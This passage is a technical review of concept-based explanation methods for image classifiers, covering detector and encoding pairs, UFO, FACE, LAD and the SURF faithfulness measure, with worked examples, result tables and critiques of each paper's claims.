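Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on eight-dimensional artificial activations with three concepts and two distractors. Each image had two patches showing one concept each, and the pair of concepts determined the class. The method found three detectors that each matched one concept perfectly, with an IoU of 1. The encoding directions also matched the true ones. The typical error in the concept strengths was 0.06, compared with 0.31 without the loss that separates each detector from the other concepts' encoding directions.

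They did not run NMF, k-means or PCA on this data, because the true directions had negative components and were not perpendicular. NMF cannot return negative components, the k-means centres would all have positive coordinates, and PCA returns only perpendicular directions. The methods are therefore compared only by their assumptions, and the data matched those of the new method exactly. The experiment shows that the training can find the right pairs when a linear model holds, but it is little evidence that such a model holds in a real network.

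To check the pairs on real networks, they took an image that contained a concept and changed its pixels to increase the detector's output. If the pair is right, the activations should move along the encoding direction. For about 90% of the pairs in two networks, the cosine between the direction of movement and the encoding direction was above 0.7. This is far better than chance in hundreds of dimensions, but the two directions could still be up to about 45° apart.

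They also compared the detectors with PCA and NMF on networks trained for several tasks. For ResNet18 with 448 directions, the constrained version had a precision of 0.82, meaning that on average 82% of the patches a detector marked had its label. NMF reached 0.67 and PCA 0.25. On VGG16, the constrained version's precision was about the same as NMF's. Its recall on ResNet18 was only 0.21, so the detectors missed most examples of their concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict sparsity goal and partly to several detectors each covering some of a concept's examples.

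These scores depend on which concepts BRODEN labels, so a detector for a real but unlabelled concept would score badly. As a check, they used CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, to compare the image regions that each detector marks. By this measure, too, the regions for one concept were more alike than with PCA or NMF, including on VGG16.

Clearer concepts did not usually have more influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average influence of a direction on ResNet18's classes was 0.61 for the constrained version, 0.69 for NMF and 0.73 for PCA. The differences were small on most other networks, and on VGG16 the new method's directions had the most influence. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a mixed direction affects many classes a little, while a clear concept affects only some.

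With the constrained loss, more directions had a statistically significant effect on at least one class. The number rose from 93 to 673 out of 1,120 on EfficientNet and from 370 to 1,353 out of 1,792 on ResNet50, but only from 291 to 304 on ResNet18. The constrained version also includes the loss that separates the pairs, so these figures reflect both changes.

### Explaining and correcting a prediction

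The pairs can also explain a single prediction. For each patch, the method uses the decoding direction to measure a concept's strength, then subtracts the concept's strength at the point of maximum uncertainty. It multiplies the difference by the dot product of the class's weights and the concept's encoding direction to get the concept's contribution to the class.

A concept's absence can also count as evidence. For a picture of a baseball field, the main contributions came from "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", and from the absence of "train" and "forest road". Only 0.28 of the class score of 19.7 remained unexplained, but a small remainder is expected with 512 directions in a 512-dimensional space. More worryingly, a correction for imperfect training reversed the sign of several contributions, including those of "train", "sky" and "wall".

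The strongest evidence for using two directions comes from a small network that classifies pictures of chess pieces as bishops, knights or rooks. Doumanoglou and colleagues printed the word "rook" in the corner of half of the rook training images. The network was 93% accurate on clean images. When every test image had the word, the network classified them all as rooks, and its accuracy fell to 34%.

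With six concepts, one detector found the word with an IoU of 0.85. Its encoding direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the difference-of-averages vector computed from labelled examples. They then corrected the activations without retraining the network, using

$$a'_t = \max\big(0,\; a_t - \sigma(w \cdot a_t - b)\,k\,v\big).$$

The correction subtracts a multiple $k$ of the encoding direction $v$ from the patches where the detector $w$ finds the word. The value of $k$ is set so that the detector's output falls to its average on patches without the word.

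Accuracy on the marked images rose from 34% to 65%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only one percentage point. Subtracting the detector's own direction instead of $v$ brought no improvement. Subtracting random directions brought no improvement in nine out of ten cases and improved accuracy by 15 points in the tenth.

After the correction, the network still classified 30% of marked bishops as rooks, and its accuracy on clean rooks fell from 92% to 82%. The shortcut was a single word in a fixed place, and Doumanoglou and colleagues had only six detectors to search and already knew what they were looking for. Finding the right concept would be much harder with hundreds of concepts and an unknown shortcut.

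### Understandability and faithfulness in one loss

Sparsity is only one way to make an explanation easier to understand. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) treat understandability and faithfulness as separate goals and combine them in one loss. Their method uses images labelled for the presence or absence of each concept and selects the concepts that best explain the network, so it does not discover new ones. They used ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, kept 309 concepts that occurred in at least 20 training images, and then removed closely correlated ones.

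UFO learns one linear function that turns activations into concept scores and another that turns the scores of the selected concepts into an output. It minimises

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{mimic}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}.$$

The first loss measures how far the explanation's output is from the network's, and the second measures how far the concept scores are from the labels. A larger $\lambda_1$ favours concepts that help reproduce the network's output, while a larger $\lambda_2$ favours scores that match the labels. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, the network's output is not used, as when fitting a TCAV vector. With $\lambda_2 = 0$, learned concept scores need not match their labels, although using the labels themselves as scores avoids this problem.

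Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the ratio of these weights that gave the best validation accuracy, and did not report how the selected concepts change with it. They did vary the definitions of the two goals. An explanation could reproduce either all of the network's class scores or only its predicted class. The concept scores could be unrestricted numbers, probabilities, or the yes-or-no labels themselves, which they consider the easiest to understand. These options give six versions, each limited to 16 or 32 concepts.

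For a ResNet18 that classifies 365 kinds of scene, they explained the 20 classes most common in the labelled images. When the goal was to reproduce all the scores, the average distance between the explanation's output and the network's was 2.20 with unrestricted numbers and 4.12 with yes-or-no labels. They conclude that making an explanation easier to understand makes it less faithful. But this pattern did not hold for a simpler network that only distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, where yes-or-no labels gave a smaller distance than probabilities (4.20 compared with 6.79).

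The definitions strongly affected which concepts UFO selected. With yes-or-no labels, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" (which counted against the class) and "pillow" when the explanation had to reproduce all the scores. When it had to reproduce only the predicted class, the top three were "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". Across pairs of versions, the two top-ten lists shared a median of one concept for the 365-scene network and two for the indoor-outdoor network.

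Some of this disagreement arises because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated concepts separately for each type of concept score, so the versions did not all choose from the same list. This cannot explain the "bedroom" example, where both versions used yes-or-no labels.

The yes-or-no versions also tended to select concepts that were larger, more common and easier to recognise from the activations. A yes-or-no label for a rare object is "no" for nearly every image, so it carries little information. An unrestricted score can vary even among images without the object, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it may carry information about other, unlabelled concepts. A concept can therefore help reproduce the network's output for reasons that have little to do with its name.

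## FACE: factorisation that must preserve the prediction

UFO can reproduce a network's output only with concepts that people have labelled. *FACE* (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction; Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) has a similar goal but needs no labels. It fits concept vectors by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), as ICE and CRAFT do, but also penalises changes in the network's prediction when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones. Yeh and colleagues had a similar aim, but FACE needs no learned map because it passes the rebuilt activations straight to the head.

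Most of the procedure comes from CRAFT. FACE takes at least 1,000 images of a class, cuts them into 64 × 64 pixel crops and factorises the crops' activations into 25 concepts, which it ranks by Sobol indices. Unlike CRAFT, it uses only images that the network classified correctly, so it is less suited to finding the concepts behind a mistake.

### A small error can change the prediction

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the head computes the "zebra" score as 20 times the second number and always gives "horse" a score of 10. The activation (6, 0.6) then scores 12 for "zebra" and 10 for "horse". If a factorisation rebuilds it as (6, 0.4), the error is only 0.2, but the "zebra" score falls to 8 and the prediction changes to "horse". Rebuilding it as (5, 0.6) gives an error five times as large but changes neither score. Under NMF's objective, (6, 0.4) is still the better reconstruction,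 because the objective measures only the distance between the original and rebuilt activations.

To measure such changes, FACE first turns the class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class $k$ the probability $e^{h_k(a)} / \sum_j e^{h_j(a)}$. Scores of 12 and 10 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If $p$ is the list of probabilities from the original activation and $q$ the list from the rebuilt one, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

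$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two lists are identical. For the change from "zebra" to "horse" it is 1.52. It is also above zero when the probabilities change but the predicted class stays the same. If the rebuilt activation were (6, 0.52), the network would still predict "zebra", but the probability of "zebra" would fall from 0.88 to 0.60, and the KL divergence would be 0.20.

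FACE adds this quantity to the usual reconstruction error, with a weight $\lambda$ that the user chooses:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\, V \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - UV^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(h(A)) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(h(UV^\top))\big).$$

The encoder and the head stay frozen, and only $U$ and $V$ change.

### Fitting the factors by gradient descent

A standard algorithm for NMF multiplies each entry of $V$ by the matching entry of $A^\top U$ divided by that of $V U^\top U$, and then updates $U$ in the same way. The entries stay non-negative because all of these numbers are non-negative, and the algorithm requires no step size. The rule works because the derivative of the squared error is the difference between two non-negative matrices. The derivative of the KL term does not have this form because it also involves the head's weights, many of which are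 negative.

Bhusal and colleagues therefore use projected gradient descent. Each step moves $U$ and $V$ slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, then sets any negative entries to zero. For example, if a step lowers an entry of 0.3 by 0.5, the result is −0.2, so the projection sets it to 0. They prove that the objective never rises if the steps are small enough, and that its value converges. Their experiments use Adam, a variant that adapts the size of each step, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

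FACE's results depend heavily on the initial values of $U$ and $V$. It takes these from a singular value decomposition of the activations, keeping only the non-negative parts. For the class "golf", the KL divergence was 0.09 with this initialisation and 1.49 with a random one. The deletion score, for which higher is better here, was 0.92 with FACE's initialisation and 0.39 with the random one.

### How much reconstruction error limits the damage

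Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". This is too strong for a network that has finished training. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that reconstruction error does limit the error in the class scores. The limit depends on the head's Lipschitz constant $L_h$, the smallest number for which

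$$\lVert h(a) - h(a') \rVert \le L_h \lVert a - a' \rVert$$

for every pair of activations. Averaged over images as a root mean square, the error in the class scores is then at most $L_h$ times the reconstruction error. For a linear head, $L_h$ is the most that the weights can stretch any vector.

In the zebra example $L_h$ is 20, so an error of 0.2 can change the scores by at most 4, which is exactly how far the zebra score fell. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem, but the theorem's limit may be too large to preserve the prediction.

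The same holds for probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax at most halves the distance between two lists of scores. In the example this gives a limit of 2, which rules nothing out because two lists of probabilities can never be more than 1.41 apart. A reconstruction error of 0.02 would lower the limit to a useful 0.2. Bhusal and colleagues base their argument on a head whose scores are all multiplied by a large constant, and Nair's limit grows in proportion to that constant. But the constant is fixed in any given network, so a small enough reconstruction error always preserves the prediction.

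Kůr and colleagues also measured how loose the limit is. They fitted PCA, NMF, k-means and two kinds of autoencoder to a ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts shared by all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For concepts fitted just before the final linear layer, the actual error in the class scores was about a quarter of the limit. For concepts fitted one stage earlier, before the network averages over the grid, it was about a tenth. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the head's output, and errors at different grid positions partly cancelled out.

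The ratio hardly depended on the method or the number of concepts, so in these tests a method with a lower reconstruction error also had a lower error in the class scores. This supports the approach of ICE and CRAFT more than FACE's argument would suggest. However, the score of the predicted class was still wrong by about 6, which would change the odds of that class by a factor of about 400 if the other scores stayed the same.

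Their second theorem connects reconstruction to completeness, measured here on class scores. Feeding the rebuilt activations to the original head is one way to recover the scores from the concepts, so the best way must be at least as accurate. When they trained additional maps from the concepts to the scores, the error fell by at most about 9%. With these concepts, a learned map like the one Yeh and colleagues use would therefore probably improve little on plain reconstruction.

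### Results against ICE, CRAFT and ACE

Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on ten classes from ImageNet, five from COCO (everyday scenes) and four from CelebA (celebrity portraits). The CelebA networks distinguish black hair, blond hair, grey hair and hats. The table gives the results for ResNet-34. For the insertion and deletion tests, the researchers edited the coefficients and measured accuracy. Both scores are defined so that higher is better.

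| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ACE | not applicable | not applicable | 0.691 | 0.510 |
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ACE | not applicable | not applicable | 0.502 | 0.577 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
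| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE has the lowest KL divergence and the best insertion and deletion scores on all three sets of images. ICE has the lowest reconstruction error everywhere but a higher KL divergence than CRAFT on ImageNet and CelebA, which supports the argument that the two can come apart. (ICE factorises grid positions and CRAFT averaged crops, so their reconstruction errors may not be strictly comparable.)

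FACE's gain in deletion score over CRAFT is not proportional to its reduction in KL divergence. On CelebA, its KL divergence is 81% lower, but its deletion score is only 0.031 higher. On ImageNet, its KL divergence is only 8% lower, but its deletion score is 0.139 higher. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that removing concepts does less damage on CelebA because the network has only four classes.

The paper's appendix reports the ACE results and describes ACE's scores as substantially lower than those of the NMF methods. That is true of insertion, but on ImageNet ACE has a higher deletion score than ICE. ACE has no step that rebuilds an activation from coefficients, and Bhusal and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the test to ACE.

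Plain NMF failed most strikingly on the COCO class "train". The network classified all of the original images correctly, but only 40% of them from CRAFT's rebuilt activations. With FACE, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class. A later and much larger comparison in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that "train" was an unusual case. Across 500 ImageNet classes, the network's predictions from rebuilt activations matched its original ones for 97.6% of images with CRAFT, 99.7% with ICE and 99.8% with FACE. On MobileNetV3-Large, a smaller network, FACE matched only 85.6%, close to CRAFT's 83.9%.

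Preserving the predicted class is also fairly easy when the concepts come from a single class. For example, the only concept could be the average activation of some zebra images that the network classified correctly, with a coefficient of 1 for every image. With a linear head, the class scores of this average activation are the averages of the images' class scores. Since "zebra" scores higher than every other class on each image, it also has the highest average score, so every rebuilt image is classified as a zebra. Accuracy is 100%, but the explanation amounts to "this looks like a typical zebra".

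FACE's explanations nearly reduce to a single concept. Bhusal and colleagues measure how unevenly importance is spread with the Gini index, which is 0 if all 25 concepts matter equally and 0.96 if only one matters. On COCO, FACE scored 0.947. An explanation with two equally important concepts and 23 irrelevant ones would score 0.92, so most of the importance must lie in a single concept. Bhusal and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a shorter explanation is easier to take in. But a concept that accounts for nearly the whole prediction may represent the class itself, not one of its parts. Removing it would produce a high deletion score without telling a reader much, even apart from Kumar and Ahuja's objection that setting a coefficient to zero can give the head an unrealistic activation.

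### The weight of the penalty

According to Bhusal and colleagues, a small penalty, such as $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, improves insertion and deletion on all three sets of images. On ImageNet and COCO, penalty weights of about 1,000 or more lower both scores sharply, and on ImageNet they also lower accuracy. On CelebA, the scores keep improving up to a weight of about 100,000. Bhusal and colleagues suggest this is because probabilities are easier to match over four classes than over a thousand. Within ImageNet, large weights badly damaged the results for "church" and "cassette" but hardly affected those for "parachute" and "French horn".

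Their measurements of the KL divergence itself make it less clear that the penalty causes the improvement. The table shows averages over 10,000 ImageNet images. The last column is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all classes, so it can be at most 2.

| Weight $\lambda$ | KL divergence | Summed probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 0.302 | 0.532 |
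| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.769 |
| $10^{5}$ | 1.744 | 1.545 |

A weight of $10^{-25}$ amounts to having no penalty, and the KL divergence is the same at $10^{-5}$, the weight that Bhusal and colleagues use for ImageNet and COCO when they vary the number of concepts. At $10^{-5}$, the penalty adds about 0.000003 to the objective. The reconstruction term is tens of thousands of times larger, even when averaged over all the entries of $A$. If FACE's main ImageNet results come from a weight this small, the penalty is too weak to have caused FACE's higher reconstruction error, which Bhusal and colleagues suggest is due to preserving the prediction.

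Larger weights should not increase the KL divergence at all. Let $R_1$ and $K_1$ be the reconstruction term and the KL divergence at the best solution for a weight $\lambda_1$, and $R_2$ and $K_2$ those for a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each solution is at least as good as the other under its own weight, so

$$R_1 + \lambda_1 K_1 \le R_2 + \lambda_1 K_2 \quad \text{and} \quad R_2 + \lambda_2 K_2 \le R_1 + \lambda_2 K_1.$$

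Adding these and simplifying gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(K_2 - K_1) \le 0$, so $K_2$ cannot exceed $K_1$. The measured values rise from 0.302 to 1.744, so gradient descent cannot have reached the best solution at every weight. The harm from large penalties may therefore come from the optimiser rather than the objective.

In another experiment, however, replacing the KL divergence with the squared error in the class scores lowered the deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824 and raised the final KL divergence from 0.220 to 0.315. The penalty therefore cannot always be negligible, but the paper does not give the weight used in this comparison. It also reports a KL divergence of 0.220 in its main results but 0.302 in the sweep, for the same network and number of images.

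On CelebA, where Bhusal and colleagues use a weight of $10^5$, the penalty probably explains the very low KL divergence. On ImageNet, however, some of FACE's lead over CRAFT could come from its starting point and optimiser. Running FACE's own code with $\lambda = 0$ and comparing its insertion and deletion scores with the main results would show how much.

### What the guarantee allows

Bhusal and colleagues support the penalty with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the summed difference between two lists of probabilities:

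$$\sum_k |p_k - q_k| \le \sqrt{2\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

FACE's KL divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet limits the summed difference in class probabilities to $\sqrt{0.44} \approx 0.66$. Every gain for one class is a loss for others, so at most half of this, 0.33, has moved between classes. For example, the probability of "zebra" could fall from 0.90 for the original activation to 0.57 for the rebuilt one. The limit applies to the average over images, so a single image may change more.

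CRAFT's KL divergence of 0.240 gives a limit of 0.69, almost the same as FACE's. The inequality holds for any two lists of probabilities, however a method found its concepts, so CRAFT and ICE have the same guarantee once someone has measured their KL divergence. All the penalty can add is a tighter limit, and on ImageNet with ResNet-34 the limit is barely tighter. The difference is larger on CelebA, with limits of 0.20 for FACE and 0.47 for CRAFT.

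The limit is also not far above the measured difference. In the sweep, a KL divergence of 0.302 limited the summed difference to at most 0.78, and the measured average was 0.53. Replacing the activations with FACE's reconstruction therefore moved about a quarter of the probability to other classes on average.

### What happens when a concept is removed

Bhusal and colleagues also claim that the penalty leads to "local linearity in the concept space". They mean that when someone changes a concept's coefficient, the network's output should change predictably and nearly in proportion. But the penalty compares predictions only at the observed activations and their reconstructions, so it doesn't directly constrain the head's output after a coefficient changes.

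Softmax remains nonlinear even when the KL divergence is zero. Suppose that a perfect reconstruction gives "zebra" a class score 6 higher than "horse", the only other class, and that three concepts contribute 2 each to this lead. Removing them one at a time lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.998 to 0.982, then to 0.881, then to 0.5, so equal contributions reduce the probability by about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.38. The class scores do change linearly, but this does not require a penalty, since ICE's contributions to a linear head also add up exactly. Kůr and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear reconstruction, regardless of how it was fitted, and note that applying softmax generally breaks this additivity.

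The penalty is also the same for any two sets of concepts that rebuild the same activations, because it depends only on the product $UV^\top$. NMF can rebuild the mixed patches (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6) exactly, either from a wheel vector (2, 1, 0) and a grass vector (0, 1, 3) or from the patches themselves, so the KL divergence is zero in both cases. Suppose the class score has weights (1, 0, −0.5) and a constant of 0.5, so that the patch (4, 3, 3) scores 3. Removing "wheel" leaves only the grass, and the score falls to −1. If the patch is itself a concept, removing it leaves nothing, and the score falls to 0.5. The two explanations therefore differ on what the network relies on, although both preserve its prediction perfectly.

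Bhusal and colleagues present agreement with the prediction as the extra assumption that unsupervised methods need to find meaningful concepts. The penalty can help when the reconstruction is imperfect, because it discourages errors in the directions the head uses. It does not separate mixed concepts, so for that FACE still depends on non-negativity and on images that show the concepts separately.

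### Concepts that people do not expect

For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept is the head and FACE's is the fur. For grey hair, CRAFT highlights the hair, ICE highlights the forehead, and FACE highlights facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network "actually relies on facial features" and warn against judging explanations by whether they match human intuition.

The warning is reasonable, and the finding is plausible because grey hair tends to go with an older face. But the disagreement between the methods does not show which of them is right. A direct test would change only the hair colour in the portraits, then only the faces, and compare the effects on the class score. The paper's deletion scores cannot settle a case like this one because they are averages over many images.

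Bhusal and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation and say the penalty's effect on how well people understand the concepts is unexplored. CRAFT's human studies do not fill this gap, because FACE's vectors come from a different objective and visibly differ from CRAFT's.

### Choosing the names first

FACE does not name its concepts, so a person has to look at the crops and decide what each one shows. In July 2026, Akash and colleagues, who include FACE's first author, proposed Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which sets the names before fitting the vectors and drops the KL penalty.

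For each class, the language model GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 short descriptions, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, then estimates where each one appears. LAD draws a small red circle around one grid position at a time and uses CLIP to measure how well the marked image matches each description. The results form a matrix $S$, with a row for each grid position and a column for each name. LAD uses $S$ in place of the coefficients $U$ and fits only the concept vectors:

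$$\min_{V \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - SV^\top \rVert_F^2.$$

With $S$ fixed, every local minimum of the problem is a global minimum, which is not true of NMF or FACE. Once the CLIP maps are ready, fitting one class takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for FACE. LAD fits new coefficients for each new image, as CRAFT does, so the final explanation may differ from CLIP's maps.

Akash and colleagues justify leaving out the penalty by noting that a small reconstruction error limits the change in the class scores, because the head acts on averaged activations. Kůr and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee, which contradicts FACE's earlier claim that reconstruction error gives no control. Averaged over 500 ImageNet classes and 364 Places365 scene classes, LAD preserved the predicted class for almost every image.

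| Images and network | Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| Places365, ResNet-50 | LAD | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| Places365, ResNet-50 | FACE | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| Places365, ResNet-50 | CRAFT | 0.868 | 0.828 |

By these scores, naming concepts lowers the deletion score by about 0.04 compared with FACE and raises the insertion score by 0.02 to 0.05. The difference in deletion varies between networks. On ResNeXt-50, LAD scored 0.867 and FACE 0.961, but on MobileNetV3-Large, where FACE was unstable, LAD scored 0.946 and FACE 0.781. Akash and colleagues attribute LAD's lower scores to its restriction to nameable concepts, since FACE can also use directions that nobody could describe.

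When they replaced the fixed maps with learned coefficients, which turns the method back into ordinary NMF, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the vectors towards what the classifier uses. The experiment shows that fixing the coefficients matters, but it doesn't show whether the names matter. Maps made from another class's descriptions would have been a useful control.

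LAD may preserve the prediction for a reason that has little to do with the names. Before fitting, CLIP's scores are fairly uniform across the descriptions. If they also varied little between positions, the fitted vectors would add up to roughly the class's average activation, which alone would preserve the prediction, as with the typical zebra. The reconstruction error somewhat supports this explanation, because it was higher with 50 concepts (1.543) than with 10 (1.477), although more concepts should allow a closer fit. However, LAD's maps for electric guitars are evidence against it, because they repeatedly place "maple neck" on the neck, while FACE's main concept moves between different parts of the guitar.

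A name can also be wrong about what the network uses. Akash and colleagues applied LAD to a network that classifies skin lesions, using BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to locate the concepts. BiomedCLIP mostly located concepts such as "irregular shape" on the border of the lesion and the skin around it, not on the texture inside, which dermatologists weigh most. The deletion score was only 0.418, compared with 0.954 for photographs of the retina, because removing the border concepts left the evidence inside the lesion in place. FACE scored even lower on the lesions, at 0.254.

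Like ConEx, LAD can find a correlation in the images only if the language model proposes it. Its descriptions include surroundings, such as "crowd in the background" for basketball, so, unlike ConEx, it does not favour the object itself. Akash and colleagues do not report testing whether people agree that the highlighted regions match the names.

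## The methods compared under one test

Bhusal and colleagues chose their own measures to test FACE, and Akash and colleagues did the same for LAD. Almost every team in this field does this, and the measures differ so much that scores from different papers cannot be compared. For example, FACE has a deletion score of 0.891, where higher is better, while ConEx has a deletion score of 8.74, where lower is better.

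In the June 2026 version of their work, Kumar and Ahuja list the measures behind seven methods. They call Yeh and colleagues' method ConceptSHAP, after its importance scores.

| Method | What the researchers do | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Paint the concept's pixels grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Fill the pixels with plausible surroundings | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Mask the pixels throughout the network | Accuracy |
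| CDISCO | Paint the pixels grey | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Set the concept's weights in the network to zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Set the concept's coefficient to zero | Class score |
| ICE | Rebuild the activation and apply the head | Relative error in the correct class's score; agreement on the predicted class |
| ConceptSHAP | Rebuild the activation with a trained map and apply the head | Accuracy relative to the network's |

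ACE, MCD, HU-MCD, CDISCO and CRAFT are tested by deleting concepts and measuring how much the network's predictions worsen. The tests for ICE and ConceptSHAP use a surrogate and do not alter the image. No two methods use the same measure, and nobody had compared the measures before Kumar and Ahuja.

### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are unreliable, partly because there is no agreed way to remove one concept without disturbing the others. Suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0) for "wheel" and (0.6, 0.8) for "grass", and a patch has a wheel coefficient of 2 and a grass coefficient of 5. Its activation is (5, 4), and with class weights of (2, 1) the score is 14. There are at least three ways to delete the wheel:

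- Setting its coefficient to zero leaves (3, 4), which scores 10.
- Removing everything that lies along the wheel direction leaves (0, 4), which scores 4, because this also removes part of the grass.
- Setting the coefficient to its average over many patches, say 1, leaves (4, 4), which scores 12.

The wheel is therefore worth 4, 10 or 2, depending on the deletion strategy. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) report in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, that real deletion scores also depend on the strategy.

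They also object that deletion can create inputs or activations unlike any the network normally processes. A nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on these, so the class score may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the concept is missing. They cite research on heatmaps in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The explanations then no longer showed the model's reliance on a feature that it still used for real inputs.

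This second objection has much less force at the last layer, at least when researchers edit activations instead of pixels. The head is linear there, so removing a given amount of a concept always changes the class score by the same amount, and Kumar and colleagues accept that the problem is "muted". Deletion also has an advantage over a surrogate, because researchers change something and observe the effect. With a surrogate, they only compare outputs on unaltered images, so it can do well with a concept that merely accompanies whatever the network uses.

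### SURF: a surrogate with nothing to train

Kumar and Ahuja call their measure Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. They want the surrogate to be simple and to use the reported importance numbers, and they want the measure to count errors on every class. ICE's measure and completeness cover only the correct or predicted class.

Let $u_{k,j}$ be the amount of concept $j$ that a method finds in an image when explaining class $k$, and $\alpha_{k,j}$ the importance it gives that concept. SURF multiplies the two, adds up the products and includes the network's own constant $b_k$:

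$$\hat{y}_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{k,j}\, u_{k,j}.$$

This has the same form as the last layer of the network. With one concept for each of 100 classes, it takes about 200 arithmetic operations, compared with 614,000 for ICE's surrogate and 205 million for the trained map.

SURF then compares the result with the network's class scores $y_k$ in two ways. With $N$ images and $C$ classes, and with $p_k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ for the probabilities that softmax computes from the two sets of scores, the errors are

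$$E_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{NC} \sum_x \sum_{k=1}^{C} |y_k - \hat{y}_k|, \qquad E_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_x \sum_{k=1}^{C} |p_k - \hat{p}_k|.$$

The probability error lies between 0 and 1. An error of 0.2 means that, on average, 20% of the surrogate's probability would have to move to other classes to match the network's probabilities.

For a small example, take the classes "zebra" and "horse" and the concepts "stripes" and "mane", with all constants zero. A method finds 2 units of stripes and 3 of mane in an image. Its importances for "zebra" are 2 and 1, and for "horse" −1 and 2. The surrogate's scores are

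$$\hat{y}_{\text{zebra}} = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3 = 7, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{horse}} = -1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 3 = 4.$$

If the network's scores are 6 and 5, the score error is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.73 and the surrogate gives it 0.95, so the probability error is 0.22. Both predict "zebra", so a measure of agreement on the predicted class would show no error.

SURF uses both errors because either can be small when the other is large. If the surrogate's scores were 16 and 15, the score error would be 10 but the probability error would be zero, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The opposite can happen when there are many classes. Suppose a network with 101 classes gives the right class a score of 8 and every other class 0, and the surrogate gives the right class 3 and matches the network on the rest. The score error is only 5/101, or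 about 0.05, but the probability of the right class falls from 0.97 to 0.17.

### Perfect and random explanations

A measure of faithfulness can't be checked against real explanations, because nobody knows how faithful they are. Kumar and Ahuja therefore made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The perfect one uses each class's weight vector in the last layer as that class's only concept, and the vector's length as the concept's importance. The second replaces the importances with random numbers, and the third also randomises the vectors.

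The test used a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table shows how often the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, followed by the probability error.

| Explanation | Completeness (trained map) | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 |
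| Random importances | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random vectors and importances | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. ICE's measure ignores importances, so an explanation with meaningless importances gets a perfect score. With the trained map, the surrogate agrees with the network on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the fully random one. Under SURF, agreement on the predicted class is 97.5% for random importances even though the probabilities are almost entirely wrong, so high class agreement can mean little.

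The 97.6% is strong evidence that a trained map can extract the prediction from meaningless concepts. But the 9% probably reflects how the map was set up and trained more than completeness itself. According to the appendix, Kumar and Ahuja gave the map only the concept score for the class in question, and the map had to produce a whole activation from that one number. In Yeh and colleagues' method, the map receives all the concept scores together.

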